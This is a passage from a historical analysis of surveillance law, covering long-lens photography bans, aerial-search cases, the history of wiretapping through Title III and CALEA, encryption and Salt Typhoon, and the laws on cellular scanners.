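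The penalties are severe on paper. A photographer can owe up to three times the victim's damages, plus a fine of $5,000 to $50,000, and must hand over the proceeds of a commercial picture. A photographer can be liable even for an attempt that produces no picture. Publishers are harder to hold liable. Only the first one to use a picture can be liable, and only if it paid for the picture and actually knew that the photographer had broken the law. Police and other officials are exempt when they are investigating a suspicion based on specific grounds.

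Few people seem to have used the law. Christine Peek, a San Jose lawyer, called it "relatively little-used" in the Daily Journal's *AB 2306* (2015) and found few published decisions explaining what it covers. The law may still have kept some photographers away from celebrities' gardens, or led to settlements without a published judgment, but nobody appears to have measured either effect.

Photographers took the risk partly because such pictures can earn large sums. In August 1997 the *Sunday Mirror* reportedly paid about £250,000 for long-lens pictures of Diana embracing Dodi Fayed on a yacht. That is several times the maximum fine for an individual under the French law, so a publisher could treat a fine as a business expense. California's rule on proceeds deals with this better, at least when someone sues the photographer. Prices have reportedly fallen a long way since then, but little of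 that is due to the law, because celebrity magazines have lost readers and celebrities now publish their own pictures.

### Police in aeroplanes

These rules did little to restrain the police. In 1982 police in Santa Clara, California, received a tip that a man named Ciraolo was growing marijuana behind his house. A six-foot outer fence and a ten-foot inner fence blocked the view from the ground, so two officers hired a plane, flew over at 1,000 feet and recognised the plants. In *California v. Ciraolo* (1986), the U.S. Supreme Court held 5–4 that they had not needed a warrant, because anyone flying past could have looked down and seen the same thing. The officers also took a photograph with an ordinary 35 mm camera, but it played little part in the ruling. One officer testified that the photograph didn't show the colour of the plants well enough to identify them.

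The same day, in *Dow Chemical Co. v. United States* (1986), the justices considered a much better camera. Dow had refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency inspect its 2,000-acre plant in Michigan a second time. The agency hired a photographer, who took about 75 pictures from as low as 1,200 feet with a mapping camera that had cost more than $22,000. When magnified, the pictures showed power lines half an inch thick. Five justices held that this was not a search either. In their view, a factory yard was closer to an open field than to a garden, and the camera was a conventional one used in mapmaking. They added that the thin wires were visible only because of the snow behind them, and that nobody could have made out a face.

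The U.S. Supreme Court has never decided whether police need a warrant to photograph someone's garden from the air with a long lens, but Alaska's highest court has. In 2012 two state troopers flew past John McKelvey's house in the woods near Fairbanks, a quarter to half a mile away, and photographed it with a lens that magnified about nine times, as if from roughly 150 to 300 feet. The pictures showed buckets with plants in a translucent greenhouse, and the troopers used them and an informant's tip to get a warrant. In *State of Alaska v. McKelvey* (2024), the Alaska Supreme Court held that the troopers should have gotten a warrant before the flight.

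The Alaska judges reached a different result partly because they were applying Alaska's constitution, which explicitly protects privacy. Alaska's courts ask whether leaving a police practice unregulated would be compatible with a free society, while federal courts look more at what people can actually do and see. Any passenger in a small plane could have photographed McKelvey's greenhouse, which was therefore an important point under the federal approach but did not settle the case in Alaska.

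The judges also criticized an assumption behind *Ciraolo*. Police may normally look at whatever is visible from a public place because people who want privacy can put up a fence or draw the blinds. McKelvey had gone further, with trees hiding his house, a gate across the drive and signs telling visitors to keep out. He could have blocked the view from the air only by covering his yard, which would have largely defeated the purpose of having one, and the judges concluded that he had already done enough to protect his privacy.

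The state argued that anyone could buy the camera. The court replied that if this were the test, constitutional protection "will shrink as technology advances". This seems right, and it is the court's most important argument for the history of cheap sensing. Federal law still gives some weight to whether a device is in general public use, a test from a 2001 case about thermal cameras. Under such a test, people lose protection from police use of a device once enough other people have bought it.

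The court was less convincing about the harm. It thought the mere possibility of such flights might discourage Alaskans from sunbathing or dancing with their children in their yards, but it cited no evidence that anyone had changed their habits. It conceded that police flights over homes might be rare because aviation fuel is expensive, but said drones could make them cheap.

The ruling is also narrow, covering only the area just around a home, when the owner has blocked the view from the ground and police use both an aircraft and a magnifying device. Two of the five justices would also have required a warrant for targeted flights without a lens. Courts in South Dakota and Wisconsin have allowed police to photograph homes from the air with telephoto or zoom lenses. The decision seems to have changed little even in Alaska. A lower court had already ruled for McKelvey in 2020, and the Alaska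 Department of Public Safety had told officers in its *DPS Training Bulletin* to get a warrant. The department did not expect the 2024 ruling to affect its current programmes, according to the Juneau Empire's *Alaska Supreme Court bars police zoom-lens aerial photos of residents’ lawns*.

### The price of a high wall

Dow's case also shows that physically protecting a site can be expensive. The company was spending at least $3.25 million a year on fences, guards, alarms and other security. Roofing over one of its open-air plants would have cost about $15 million in 1978, and the roof would have trapped toxic fumes in an accident. Instead, Dow's staff noted the registration numbers of suspicious planes, traced the pilots and asked for their film, and the company sued those who refused. That may have worked against competitors, but it did not stop the government from taking aerial photographs.

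Households face the same problem on a smaller scale. Curtains are cheap and block the view through any lens, but they also block daylight. Outdoors, distance is expensive because it requires land. Keeping photographers 100 metres from a house on every side takes about three hectares, and 200 metres takes more than twelve. A photographer can make up for the extra distance by doubling the focal length with an adapter that costs a few hundred dollars, at some loss of light and sharpness. Walls and hedges help more, but a photographer may be able to see over them from a higher position.

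So physical defences against long lenses mainly protect people with land and money. This inequality mattered less than it might have, because magazines paid for pictures of film stars and princesses, who could often afford walls and lawyers. Most other people were safe because nobody would pay for a picture of them in the garden, but the Fosters were not, because their neighbour wanted pictures of ordinary people.

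No legislature seems to have seriously considered restricting long lenses. Many American stadiums turn away spectators who bring them, but anyone can buy one. Paparazzi use the same equipment as sports photographers, birdwatchers and astronomers, who mostly harm nobody with it. Nor is there an obvious way to build in a safeguard, since a person 100 metres away would not hear a shutter or notice a small light. Camera glasses are different because they work at close range. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1130* (2026) describes a California bill that would ban the sale of wearable recorders without a noticeable indicator.

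The First Amendment would also have been an obstacle for American legislators. Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union writes in Technology and Society's *Personal Rights in the Age of Omnipresent Cameras* (2017) that courts have broadly recognised a right to photograph whatever is visible from a public place. Putting pressure on the picture trade was easier, because a fairly small number of editors decided what to buy, but such pressure works only on photographers who need an editor to pay them.

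## Wiretaps and the state's monopoly on listening

In 1968, American legislators came close to reserving wiretaps for the police, which they never tried to do with long lenses. States had already been banning wiretaps for a century, mostly without success.

### Tapping a copper line

On the old telephone network, a pair of copper wires ran from a subscriber's phone to the local exchange. Speech made the current rise and fall, and anyone who connected an earpiece across the pair could hear both sides of the call. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, in *Wiretapping and Surveillance* (2015), describes the basic equipment as a repairman's handset with two metal clips. A tapper could also connect the line to an unused pair of wires and listen from a more comfortable place.

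The hard part of tapping a telephone was finding the right pair of wires. Raymond Smith, a manager at New Jersey Bell, explained why under oath at the New Jersey Legislature's *Second Public Hearing* (1956) on wiretapping. The largest underground cables held 2,100 pairs, and anyone who cut into a cable would cause so many faults that the company would notice at once. A tapper therefore had to work at a terminal box, on a pole or in a basement, and Smith thought the tapper would need the pair's number, which only a few employees could look up.

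Bernard Spindel, a professional wiretapper, testified next that he had never needed the number. He followed the wire from the house to its pole. If that pole was a bad place to work, he clipped his handset to the neighbouring pair, had the operator ring it, and told whoever answered that he was checking the wires and needed the address, which might be three blocks away. Pairs that were side by side in one box were usually side by side in the next, so he could find his target's pair in the box at that address.

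Spindel showed the legislators two parts, costing less than $10 together, that would turn any radio or record player into a tapping device. Another $50 or so would make an ordinary tape recorder automatic. His own machine started when the subscriber lifted the receiver, stopped when the call ended, and could record more than seven hours of conversation. Like the GPS tracker decades later, it saved the cost of having someone on duty. Spindel made this equipment and enjoyed showing off, but Smith had already conceded Spindel's main point, that an ingenious person could trace a wire from a house and tap it at night.

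Subscribers could do very little about it. In *Who Else is Listening?* (Collier's, 1955), a professional tapper, probably Spindel, wrote that he had come up against commercial "tap testers" about 25 times and none had detected him. He estimated that the equipment to check a single room cost at least $25,000. The best cheap defence he could suggest was a payphone beside a neon sign, whose transformer would drown out one type of bug.

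### Bans that nobody enforced

California banned the interception of telegrams in 1862. Two years later, according to The New Republic, D.C. Williams became the first American convicted of wiretapping, for sending the contents of business telegrams to stockbrokers. Illinois and New York banned telephone taps in 1895. About twenty years later, a New York legislative committee found that the police had been tapping lines anyway, with the telephone company's help.

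The most important early case came from Seattle, where Roy Olmstead ran a Prohibition-era smuggling business with at least 50 staff and sales of more than $2 million a year. Federal agents tapped eight telephones for nearly five months and typed 775 pages of notes. They connected the taps in the basement of a large office building and in the streets near the smugglers' houses, so they never trespassed on the defendants' property.

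In *Olmstead v. United States* (1928), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that federal agents who tapped telephone wires without entering the defendants' property had not carried out a search and had needed no warrant. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that the Fourth Amendment protected people, houses, papers and belongings, that the agents had used only their hearing, and that the wires beyond a house were no more part of it than the road outside. Wiretapping was a crime in Washington State, but the majority held that this was no reason to exclude the evidence. Justice Louis Brandeis dissented, warning that the government might one day reproduce papers in court without taking them from the drawer.

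The telephone companies sided with the smugglers. In their brief, they counted 28 states that had made wiretapping a crime, and argued that such laws would not be enough if courts kept accepting wiretap evidence. *Privacy* (Stevens and Doyle, 2001) gives a higher count of at least 41 of the 48 states, but that count includes laws that only barred telephone and telegraph staff from revealing messages.

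Taft had pointed out that Congress could protect telephone calls by statute, and in 1934 it did. Under Section 605 of the Communications Act, no unauthorized person could "intercept any communication and divulge or publish" its contents. The Justice Department argued that this did not apply to its own officers. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in December 1937, according to material published by the Church Committee, a 1970s Senate inquiry into intelligence agencies. Two years later the Court also excluded evidence that agents had found by following leads from a tap.

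The department then argued that, because the statute used the word "and", an agent broke it only if he both intercepted a call and divulged it. An agent who told only other officials, it reasoned, had not divulged the call. The law professor Herman Schwartz writes that this reading left the statute with little effect, and that federal agents, state police and private people all tapped extensively. In the spring of 1955, the FBI was tapping nearly 150 phones in national security cases.

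From 1938, New York police could get a court order for a wiretap, but in 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that officers acting under such an order still broke federal law if they revealed what they had heard. Federal prosecutors did not charge the officers, and four other states soon passed laws allowing wiretap evidence in their own courts.

### The private tapping trade

On 11 February 1955, two detectives and two telephone company investigators searched an apartment on East 55th Street in Manhattan. They found stolen equipment with direct lines into six exchanges, which covered some of the most expensive property in the city. According to Bunk's *When New York City was a Wiretapper's Dream*, the customers included the drug company Pfizer, which had paid more than $60,000 to listen to two competitors during a patent fight, and the socialite John Jacob Astor VI, who wanted someone to keep track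 of his wife.

Two telephone company employees had connected the raided room to the exchange's main frame, where all the lines came together, but the room could handle only about 100 lines at a time. The often-cited figure of 50,000 to 100,000 makes more sense as the number of phones within reach, which is how Time's *The Line Was Very Busy* uses it. Accounts of the raid often give it as the number of people whose phones were tapped over 15 months. That is very unlikely, because the tappers would have had to switch to a new set of 100 lines more than once a day to get through even 50,000 subscribers. A jury convicted John Broady, the private detective in charge, on 16 counts.

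Samuel Dash, a former Philadelphia prosecutor, showed that the trade extended well beyond one apartment. He had defended police wiretapping before Congress in 1955. The next year a foundation of the Pennsylvania bar hired him to study the practice, and he interviewed more than 300 people, most of whom had tapped phones, ordered taps or approved them. *The Eavesdroppers*, which he published with two co-authors in 1959, reported that more than 60 private detectives advertised illegal wiretapping in the Los Angeles yellow pages. Chicago's police had a unit of over 40 officers for tapping wires, although Illinois banned wiretapping outright. Since 1934, federal prosecutors had taken only one person to trial for wiretapping.

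Dash's numbers are less reliable than his general picture. He reported that plainclothes police in New York planted as many as 100 illegal taps a day, or 36,500 a year at that pace. The tapper in Collier's estimated 4,000 illegal taps a year in the city, by police and private people together. Both men were guessing about a crime that leaves almost no trace, and only a handful of Dash's sources let him name them. Manhattan's district attorney, who had offered to help with the research, called the account of his city untrue. The sixty printed advertisements are hard to dispute, though, and they show how little the tappers feared the law.

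### Berger, Katz and Title III

The U.S. Supreme Court replaced *Olmstead* in two steps in 1967. The first case began when a bar owner complained that New York officials wanted bribes for liquor licences. A judge let investigators hide a recorder in a lawyer's office for 60 days, and the recordings led to the conviction of a go-between named Berger. In *Berger v. New York*, the Court held that recording a conversation was a search and that New York's eavesdropping law was too broad. The law let police listen for two months on one application. They did not have to specify a crime or the conversations they wanted, or stop once they had heard them.

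The Supreme Court decided *Katz v. United States* six months after *Berger*. FBI agents had attached a recorder to the outside of a Los Angeles telephone booth where Charles Katz placed bets. They had not entered the booth, but the justices ruled that a search no longer required a trespass. Later courts adopted the test of a reasonable expectation of privacy from a separate opinion by Justice John Marshall Harlan. The majority also indicated that the surveillance had been narrow enough that a judge could have approved it if the agents had asked. Justice Hugo Black wrote in dissent that *Berger* had seemed to put almost insuperable obstacles in the way of a valid wiretap law, whereas the *Katz* opinion contained instructions for legislators on how to write one.

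Congress followed those instructions in June 1968 with Title III of a large crime bill. Police can tap a phone only to investigate listed crimes, and only if a judge finds good evidence and accepts that ordinary methods will not work. An order lasts up to 30 days, though a judge can extend it. Officers must try to avoid recording innocent conversations, and the person tapped must be told afterwards and can challenge the evidence before trial. Anyone else who taps a phone faces up to five years in prison, and victims can sue. Congress also banned making, selling or advertising devices designed mainly for secret interception, but it allowed people to record their own calls.

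Judges have rarely refused wiretap requests. *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age* (1997), a law review article critical of the system, reports that they approved 6,598 taps between 1989 and 1995 without refusing one. The list of crimes for which taps were allowed grew from 26 to 95 by 1996. In one case, agents listened to two out of every three minutes of each call, 8,126 minutes in all. Only 223 minutes were relevant, but an appeals court ruled that the agents had made a sufficient effort to avoid innocent talk.

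Yet police tapping is still uncommon. Judges authorized 1,735 taps in 2025, 873 of them federal, down from a total of 4,148 in 2015, according to the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts' *Wiretap Report 2025*. Neither total includes taps for foreign intelligence. Cost probably holds the number down more than the judges do. The average tap in 2025 cost $92,963 and lasted 47 days, or roughly $2,000 a day. Someone has to listen, and the law requires them to keep deciding whether to stop listening.

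### Why the 1968 law worked better

Private wiretapping continued after 1968. In 2008 a court sentenced Anthony Pellicano, a detective with Hollywood clients, to 15 years in prison after he tapped phones with help from a former telephone company technician. But detectives could no longer advertise the service in the yellow pages without risking prosecution. A federal commission that reviewed Title III found that the law's penalties and controls on devices had reduced illegal tapping. President Jimmy Carter listed this among the commission's most significant findings. Nobody has good counts of illegal taps from before or after 1968, so the size of the reduction is unknown.

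The telephone company's control over the network is an obvious possible explanation, but that control was useful only once the company had a clear reason to use it. The company owned the poles, boxes and exchanges and could inspect any line. It had owned them in 1934 too, yet for decades its staff helped police and sometimes private tappers. *The Listeners*, a review in Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Books of a history by Brian Hochman, stresses how much tapping depended on informal arrangements between officials and the telephone industry. The company also had a motive for keeping quiet about taps, since it was selling private conversation. Title III gave it a simple rule, to help police who had a court order and refuse everyone else, and in 1970 Congress let judges compel that help.

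The ban on devices can have done little to stop the tapping of copper wires, because a repairman's handset and $10 worth of ordinary parts have many innocent uses. It probably did more to curb advertising and the use of hidden microphones, which have few innocent uses. Tappers have trouble finding customers without advertising, and police can easily find those who advertise anyway.

Giving police a lawful way to wiretap seems to have mattered most. Under the 1934 rule, the officers who should have enforced the ban were breaking it themselves. In Los Angeles they hired private tappers to get around California's law, and were unlikely to arrest the people they hired. After 1968 police could do their own tapping openly and use the results in court, so they no longer needed private tappers, though they could lose the evidence if they broke the rules. The new offence was also easier to prove,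 since prosecutors did not have to show that a tapper had told anyone what he heard.

Changes in family law may partly explain the decline in private wiretapping. The Nation's *What Was the Wiretap?* reports that many private customers in the 1950s wanted evidence for a divorce. New York allowed divorce only for adultery until the late 1960s, and in 1970 California became the first state to stop requiring proof of fault. A husband who could get a divorce without proving an affair had less reason to pay someone to record one. Demand from spouses might therefore have fallen even if wiretap law had not changed, but divorce reform would not have reduced demand from companies like Pfizer.

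The ban restricted private people more than it did the state. Title III did not cover national security wiretaps, and the Nixon administration used them against journalists and its own officials. A 1978 law required a special court's approval for such taps, but after the attacks of September 2001 the National Security Agency listened to some Americans' international calls for years without it.

### Building access into the network

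For most of the century, police relied, as Spindel did, on the fact that a call ran along a known pair of wires. *Electronic Surveillance in a Digital Age*, a 1995 study for Congress, explains that before 1984 AT&T set the standards for nearly the whole American telephone system, which worked the same way everywhere. Then an antitrust settlement broke up the company. New carriers bought different equipment, mobile phones spread, and features such as call forwarding meant that a call might never reach the wires police were tapping.

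After the FBI asked for help, Congress passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) in October 1994. It requires carriers to build their networks so that they can pick out one customer's calls and the numbers involved, and deliver them to police who have a court order. The FBI's *Information Concerning Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1996) explained that many future taps would start inside the carriers' equipment, so the government would tell carriers how many simultaneous taps to allow for. In 2005 regulators extended the requirement to broadband providers and to internet calling services that connect with ordinary phones.

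Critics doubted that police were becoming less able to conduct surveillance. *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age* points out that mobile phones were easy to tap at central switches, and that in some cities so many agencies wanted to tap them that carriers had to add capacity. Mobile networks also recorded roughly where each phone was. The FBI had predicted in 1991 that digital telephones would improve its ability to collect and analyse information. It was right about that and about some calls becoming harder to intercept.

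CALEA left two gaps that later became very important. Congress exempted online information services and did not require carriers to decrypt a message unless they had supplied the encryption and had the key. In 1993, the Clinton administration had proposed keeping access to encrypted calls by putting a government-designed chip, the Clipper chip, in phones. Two agencies would each hold half of a spare key. In 1994, a researcher at AT&T found a way to use the chip's encryption while defeating the spare key. Few people bought the phones, and the plan collapsed.

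### Encrypted messages and Salt Typhoon

With end-to-end encryption, only the phones at each end of a conversation have the keys. The company carrying the message sees scrambled data, so a court order to the company produces no readable text. WhatsApp finished switching this on for more than a billion users in April 2016. Unlike the tap testers of the 1950s, encryption protected people who had never thought about wiretaps and did not have to buy or install anything extra.

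Official counts show that encryption now keeps police from reading messages on many of their wiretaps. According to the *Wiretap Report 2005*, federal officers encountered no encryption that year, and state officers encountered it 13 times and decrypted the messages every time. In 2025 officers encountered it on 525 taps, or 37 percent of those on which prosecutors filed reports. They could not read the messages on 486 of the 525 (93 percent).

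These figures could overstate or understate how much encryption hinders wiretaps. A tap counts as encrypted even if officers also picked up plenty of ordinary calls and texts, but the count leaves out investigators who never applied for a tap because they knew their suspect used an encrypted app. The FBI has also damaged its own case with bad numbers. In 2018 the privacy group EPIC drew attention to a Washington Post report that the bureau had given Congress "grossly inflated" figures for encrypted devices it could not open.

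The police argument for access rests on the bargain in Title III, under which private people lost the right to tap and police kept it under a judge's supervision. End-to-end encryption changes those terms without a vote, because a technology company's design decision can defeat an order that a judge approved after examining the evidence. Supporters of access cite kidnappings, terrorism and the sexual abuse of children, where the messages may be the only evidence. More than four-fifths of wiretap applications in 2025 involved drugs, but the other cases are no less serious.

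The security argument is that others can steal or misuse access built for the police. In Greece in 2004 and 2005, intruders switched on the interception software in Vodafone's exchanges and listened to about 100 phones, including the prime minister's. In the autumn of 2024, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced that hackers working for China had broken into several American telephone companies. The group, which Microsoft had named Salt Typhoon, stole customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people in government and politics. It also copied information about court-ordered surveillance, which could reveal to a foreign government which of its agents the Americans were watching.

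Salt Typhoon is strong evidence for the security side, though people sometimes overstate it. The hackers got into many networks through ordinary weaknesses such as unpatched routers, and carriers would have had call records to steal even without CALEA. But the law ensured that every large carrier had a system for listening to its customers, which included a list of targets.

That December, CISA advised senior officials and politicians to use only end-to-end encrypted messaging. An FBI official recommended "responsibly managed" encryption, the bureau's term for encryption that the provider can still unlock under a court order. Standard versions of WhatsApp and Signal would not qualify. The government was therefore advising its most exposed people to use the kind of product that the FBI had complained about for a decade.

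Several proposals are meant to give police access without weakening encryption for everyone. In 2018 two officials at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, suggested that a messaging company could silently add an investigator to a suspect's conversation. The encryption would stay intact, but the company would have to deceive its users about who was in the conversation, and a hacker or a hostile government could use the same feature. Suspects could also move to free software from a country that did not require the feature.

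Police can instead break into a suspect's phone, persuade someone in the conversation to hand over the messages, or ask the company for the times and addresses of messages, which encryption often doesn't hide. The FBI secretly ran an encrypted phone service called Anom and sold about 12,000 devices to criminals, leading to more than 800 arrests in 2021. These methods take more work than a wiretap and work poorly in some cases, and police who break into phones have a reason to leave security flaws unrepaired. Even so, the argument against compulsory access looks stronger at present. Hackers have broken into interception systems more than once, and nobody has shown how many serious cases fail because police can't read messages.

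In 2026 American messaging companies can still offer encryption they cannot undo, and telephone carriers must still maintain their interception systems. After Salt Typhoon, the Federal Communications Commission ruled in January 2025 that CALEA also required carriers to secure their networks against intruders. Under new leadership, it withdrew the ruling that November, arguing that carriers were already improving their security voluntarily. Britain has pressed companies harder. In early 2025 it secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted backups, and Apple responded by withdrawing its strongest backup encryption from British customers.

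## Radio scanners and the move to encrypted signals

A wiretapper on the old telephone network had to find the right pair of wires. Once part of a call travelled by radio, an eavesdropper could listen from home with only a receiver. The first commercial cellular network in the United States opened in Chicago in October 1983, and within a few years many Americans were having private conversations over unencrypted radio.

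A cellular network divides a city into cells, each with its own low-power base station. The first networks sent speech between the phone and the base station by frequency modulation (FM), the method used in FM music broadcasts. The frequency of the radio signal rose and fell with the speaker's voice, and any FM receiver tuned to the right channel could turn the signal back into speech.

A scanner is a receiver that steps quickly through a range of frequencies and stops when it finds a signal. Most owners bought one to hear the police, aircraft or ships, but a scanner that covered the cellular band could pick up telephone calls just as easily. Its range for calls was five to ten miles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Pilfering Calls Off Cell Phones Violates Law*. Some old television sets could also receive the calls, because regulators had reassigned the frequencies of the highest UHF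 channels to cellular phones.

Listeners could rarely choose whom they heard, and they usually lost a call when the caller drove into another cell, because the network moved it to a new frequency. For some people, this unpredictability was part of the fun. One manufacturer, Regency Electronics, advertised that radio telephone conversations offered more intrigue than most soap operas.

### A ban on listening

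In October 1986 Congress passed the Electronic Communications Privacy Act (ECPA), which clarified that the wiretap law of 1968 covered cellular calls. Hobbyists objected that merely listening should not be a crime. The Senate Committee on the Judiciary replied in *Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986* (1986) that the 1968 law already forbade deliberately listening to calls carried partly by wire, as nearly all cellular calls were, and that callers' privacy mattered more than the hobby.

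Congress still made concessions to hobbyists. People who came across a call by accident while tuning committed no offence, and a first offender with no unlawful or commercial purpose faced only a $500 fine. ECPA did not protect the radio part of calls on cordless home phones, because an ordinary AM radio could pick up some of these calls. Congress extended protection to them in 1994.

Justice Department officials told Congress in March 1986 that they were concerned about enforcing a broad ban, and asked it to exempt people who scanned for recreation. They preferred to protect only encrypted calls, though they accepted that cellular customers expected privacy. Dynascan, a cordless phone maker, warned that a ban would give callers a false sense of security and discourage companies from developing real protection.

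Prosecutors brought very few cases. *Cell phone snooping* (Thompson, 1997) gives several reasons, the most important being that nobody can detect a person listening to a radio. A wiretapper has to touch the line and may leave a clip or a recorder behind, whereas a scanner takes nothing from the network. Prosecutors also had to prove that the listener meant to intercept the call, and many people thought that anyone who talked over the air had given up their privacy.

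Thompson did not find the lack of prosecutions very troubling, partly because victims could sue and callers could buy phones that were harder to intercept. Thompson was right about the phones, but the argument about lawsuits is weak because a victim can't sue an eavesdropper she doesn't know about.

### A ban on scanners

ECPA also kept the 1968 ban on devices "primarily useful" for secret interception, but the ban was little use against scanners. *Communications Privacy in the Digital Age* points out that it is hard to prove a radio is primarily for eavesdropping when it also receives transmissions from fire engines and aircraft.

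Cellular companies didn't want the public to think their product was insecure. Hackaday's *Why your scanner has a hole in it* (2020) describes the worry that followed after an embarrassing conversation involving Diana, Princess of Wales, leaked and the press attributed the leak to a scanner. In 1992 Congress used the Telephone Disclosure and Dispute Resolution Act (TDDRA), a law mostly about premium-rate phone lines, to ban manufacturers from making or importing scanners that received the cellular bands or that a user could readily alter to do so.

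Manufacturers had until April 1994 to comply with the act. Before it, more than 22 brands of scanner could receive cellular calls, according to the House Committee on Commerce's *Wireless Privacy Enhancement Act of 1999* (1999), and people could still sell and use existing ones. In January 1997 the Los Angeles Times reported that Americans had 42 million cellular phones and 10 million to 15 million scanners that could pick up cellular calls. The scanner estimate seems to have come from the cellular industry, which wanted tougher laws, but half that number would still be at least 5 million scanners.

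Owners of some new scanners could restore the missing frequencies by clipping a single component, and in February 1997 a House subcommittee watched a demonstration of how easy this was. The FCC's *Rules To Further Ensure That Scanning Receivers Do Not Receive Cellular Radio* (1999) therefore required manufacturers to make the tuning circuits inaccessible and to design scanners that would probably stop working if anyone tampered with them. The commission also kept circuit diagrams out of its public files. The rules took effect in October 1999, but they too left older scanners in use.

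That year the House also voted to explicitly outlaw modifying scanners and to extend the ban to newer kinds of phone. The vote was 404–3, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *House passes bill to criminalize call monitoring*. The Senate never passed the bill.

### The Gingrich call

On 21 December 1996, John and Alice Martin were driving in Florida when a scanner John had bought at Radio Shack picked up a conference call between Newt Gingrich, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, and other leading Republicans. The Martins recognized some of the voices and recorded them. The Republicans were discussing how to limit the damage from an ethics case against Gingrich. He had agreed not to organize a counterattack, but on the call he seemed to be organizing one.

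The Martins gave the tape to Jim McDermott, the senior Democrat on the House Ethics Committee, and within days *The New York Times* and two other newspapers had printed the conversation. The couple said they had not modified the scanner. If so, it could already receive cellular calls when a shop sold it to them, more than two years after the manufacturing deadline. The sale was legal if the scanner was old stock.

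The Martins pleaded guilty in April 1997, and a judge fined them $500 each. The maximum was by then $5,000, with no prison term, according to the Justice Department's *Martins Plead Guilty and Are Sentenced in Cell Phone Case* (1997). Investigators caught them only because they had handed over the tape and talked about it at a press conference. If they had listened and told no one, they would have run almost no risk of being caught.

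### Publishing a call that someone else recorded

To discourage eavesdropping, federal law also made it a crime for people to disclose a call that they knew had been illegally intercepted. The U.S. Supreme Court limited that rule in *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001).

In May 1993 Gloria Bartnicki, the chief negotiator for a Pennsylvania teachers' union, was talking on her cellular phone to the union's president about a pay dispute with the local school board. He suggested that they might have to go to board members' homes and blow off their front porches. Someone recorded the call and left the tape in the mailbox of a man who opposed the union's demands. That man passed it to Fred Vopper, a radio host, who played it on the air. Nobody ever identified the person who made the recording.

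The Court ruled 6–3 that Bartnicki and her colleague could not collect damages from Vopper, because he had played no part in the interception and the recording concerned a matter of public interest. The government had argued that banning publication would give eavesdroppers less reason to record calls. The majority found little evidence for this and thought the normal way to deter a crime was to punish whoever committed it. Chief Justice William Rehnquist, in dissent, replied that this doesn't work when nobody can find that person. He also argued that people speak less freely when they fear that a stranger may broadcast their conversation.

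Rehnquist had the better argument about deterrence, at least for scanners. But the ruling is narrower than the vote suggests, because two of the six justices in the majority relied partly on the threat of violence and would not have protected the publication of purely private matters. It also does not protect everyone who passes on a tape. John Boehner, a Republican congressman who had joined the Gingrich call from a car in Florida, sued McDermott for leaking it. In 2007 a federal appeals court ruled for Boehner, because McDermott had a duty of confidentiality as a member of the Ethics Committee. McDermott had to pay $60,000 in damages and Boehner's legal fees.

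### Why digital calls were harder to hear

Casual listening ended when customers moved to digital phones during the 1990s and early 2000s. In its 1999 report, the House committee put the cost of intercepting an analog call at $200 and a digital one at $10,000 to $30,000. The switch therefore made eavesdropping 50 to 150 times as expensive, while nearly every other change in this history made sensing cheaper.

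Digital coding and encryption made calls harder to intercept in different ways. A digital phone measures the speaker's voice thousands of times a second and compresses the measurements into a stream of bits. It sends the bits in short bursts, or spreads them over a wide band of frequencies, so that several phones can share a channel. An analog scanner tuned to that channel plays only a buzz or a hiss. But the coding uses no secret key, so anyone with suitable equipment and the technical standard can turn the bits back into speech. Encryption scrambles the bits with a key held by the phone and the network, so someone without the key has to break the cipher first. The Senate committee had drawn the same distinction in 1986, when it wrote that converting an analog signal to digital form did not by itself count as encryption.

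Digital coding seems to have been enough to stop casual listeners, even though the encryption on early digital phones was often poor. In 1997 the cryptographers David Wagner, Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey broke the cipher that hid the numbers people dialled on American digital phones, and noted that one common type of voice scrambling was also weak. Few hobbyists started listening to digital calls, because they had no cheap equipment for it.

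In the 2000s many American police forces switched to digital radios without encrypting them. Manufacturers began to sell scanners that decoded the signal, and hobbyists who could afford one went on listening. This was legal for police calls. The same could have happened with digital cellular calls, but the FCC's 1999 rules barred scanners from turning them into speech. One stated purpose of the House committee's own bill had been to prevent a market in cheap digital scanners.

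The ban on devices may have worked better for digital phones than for analog ones. In 1994 millions of people already owned scanners that could receive analog calls, but hardly anyone owned one that could receive digital calls, so regulators could keep digital scanners out of shops from the start. How much the ban contributed is uncertain, because networks also improved their encryption. By about 2012, hobbyists could buy a general-purpose receiver for about $20 and decode signals on a laptop, so digital coding without encryption would no longer have protected callers for long.

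### Who paid for the change

Cellular carriers paid for the new base stations and recovered the cost through their customers' bills. Customers also had to replace their phones, though carriers often subsidized the new ones in return for a long contract. Congress did not order or fund the change.

Carriers probably spent the money more for capacity than for privacy. Their radio spectrum was fixed, and by the industry's account in 1997, their customer base was doubling every 18 months. One common digital system fitted three calls into a channel that had carried a single analog call, so a carrier that needed room for more customers would have wanted digital equipment even if nobody had owned a scanner.

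Carriers were also losing money to fraud. Analog phones identified themselves by broadcasting their serial and telephone numbers unencrypted. Thieves collected these numbers beside busy roads and programmed them into other phones, whose calls then appeared on the victims' bills. The industry estimated its losses at about $650 million in 1995, and carriers usually had to cancel the false charges. Digital phones could prove their identity with a secret number that they never transmitted, so thieves could not copy it off the air.

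Eavesdropping, by contrast, mostly hurt customers, who had no reason to complain if they didn't know anyone was listening. This helps explain why carriers had not encrypted analog calls. Cost was another major reason. While Congress was considering ECPA, a witness for Tandy, which owned Radio Shack, estimated that really secure encryption would cost $3,000 to $4,000 per phone. Digital phones already turned speech into bits, which a chip could encrypt cheaply.

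The FCC required the original cellular carriers to keep an analog service until February 2008, years after most customers had switched to digital. The ban on scanners that receive the old frequencies is still in force. Hackaday says this is mainly because repealing it would take so much political effort.

### Fake cell towers

In *Your Secret Stingray's No Secret Anymore* (2014), Stephanie Pell and Christopher Soghoian argue that the calls were vulnerable because carriers sent them unencrypted, and that Congress was wrong to outlaw new scanners in the 1990s without exploring ways to make the networks more secure. The ban did not remove the millions of scanners already in use. Pell and Soghoian warn that legislators were about to repeat the mistake with a more powerful device.

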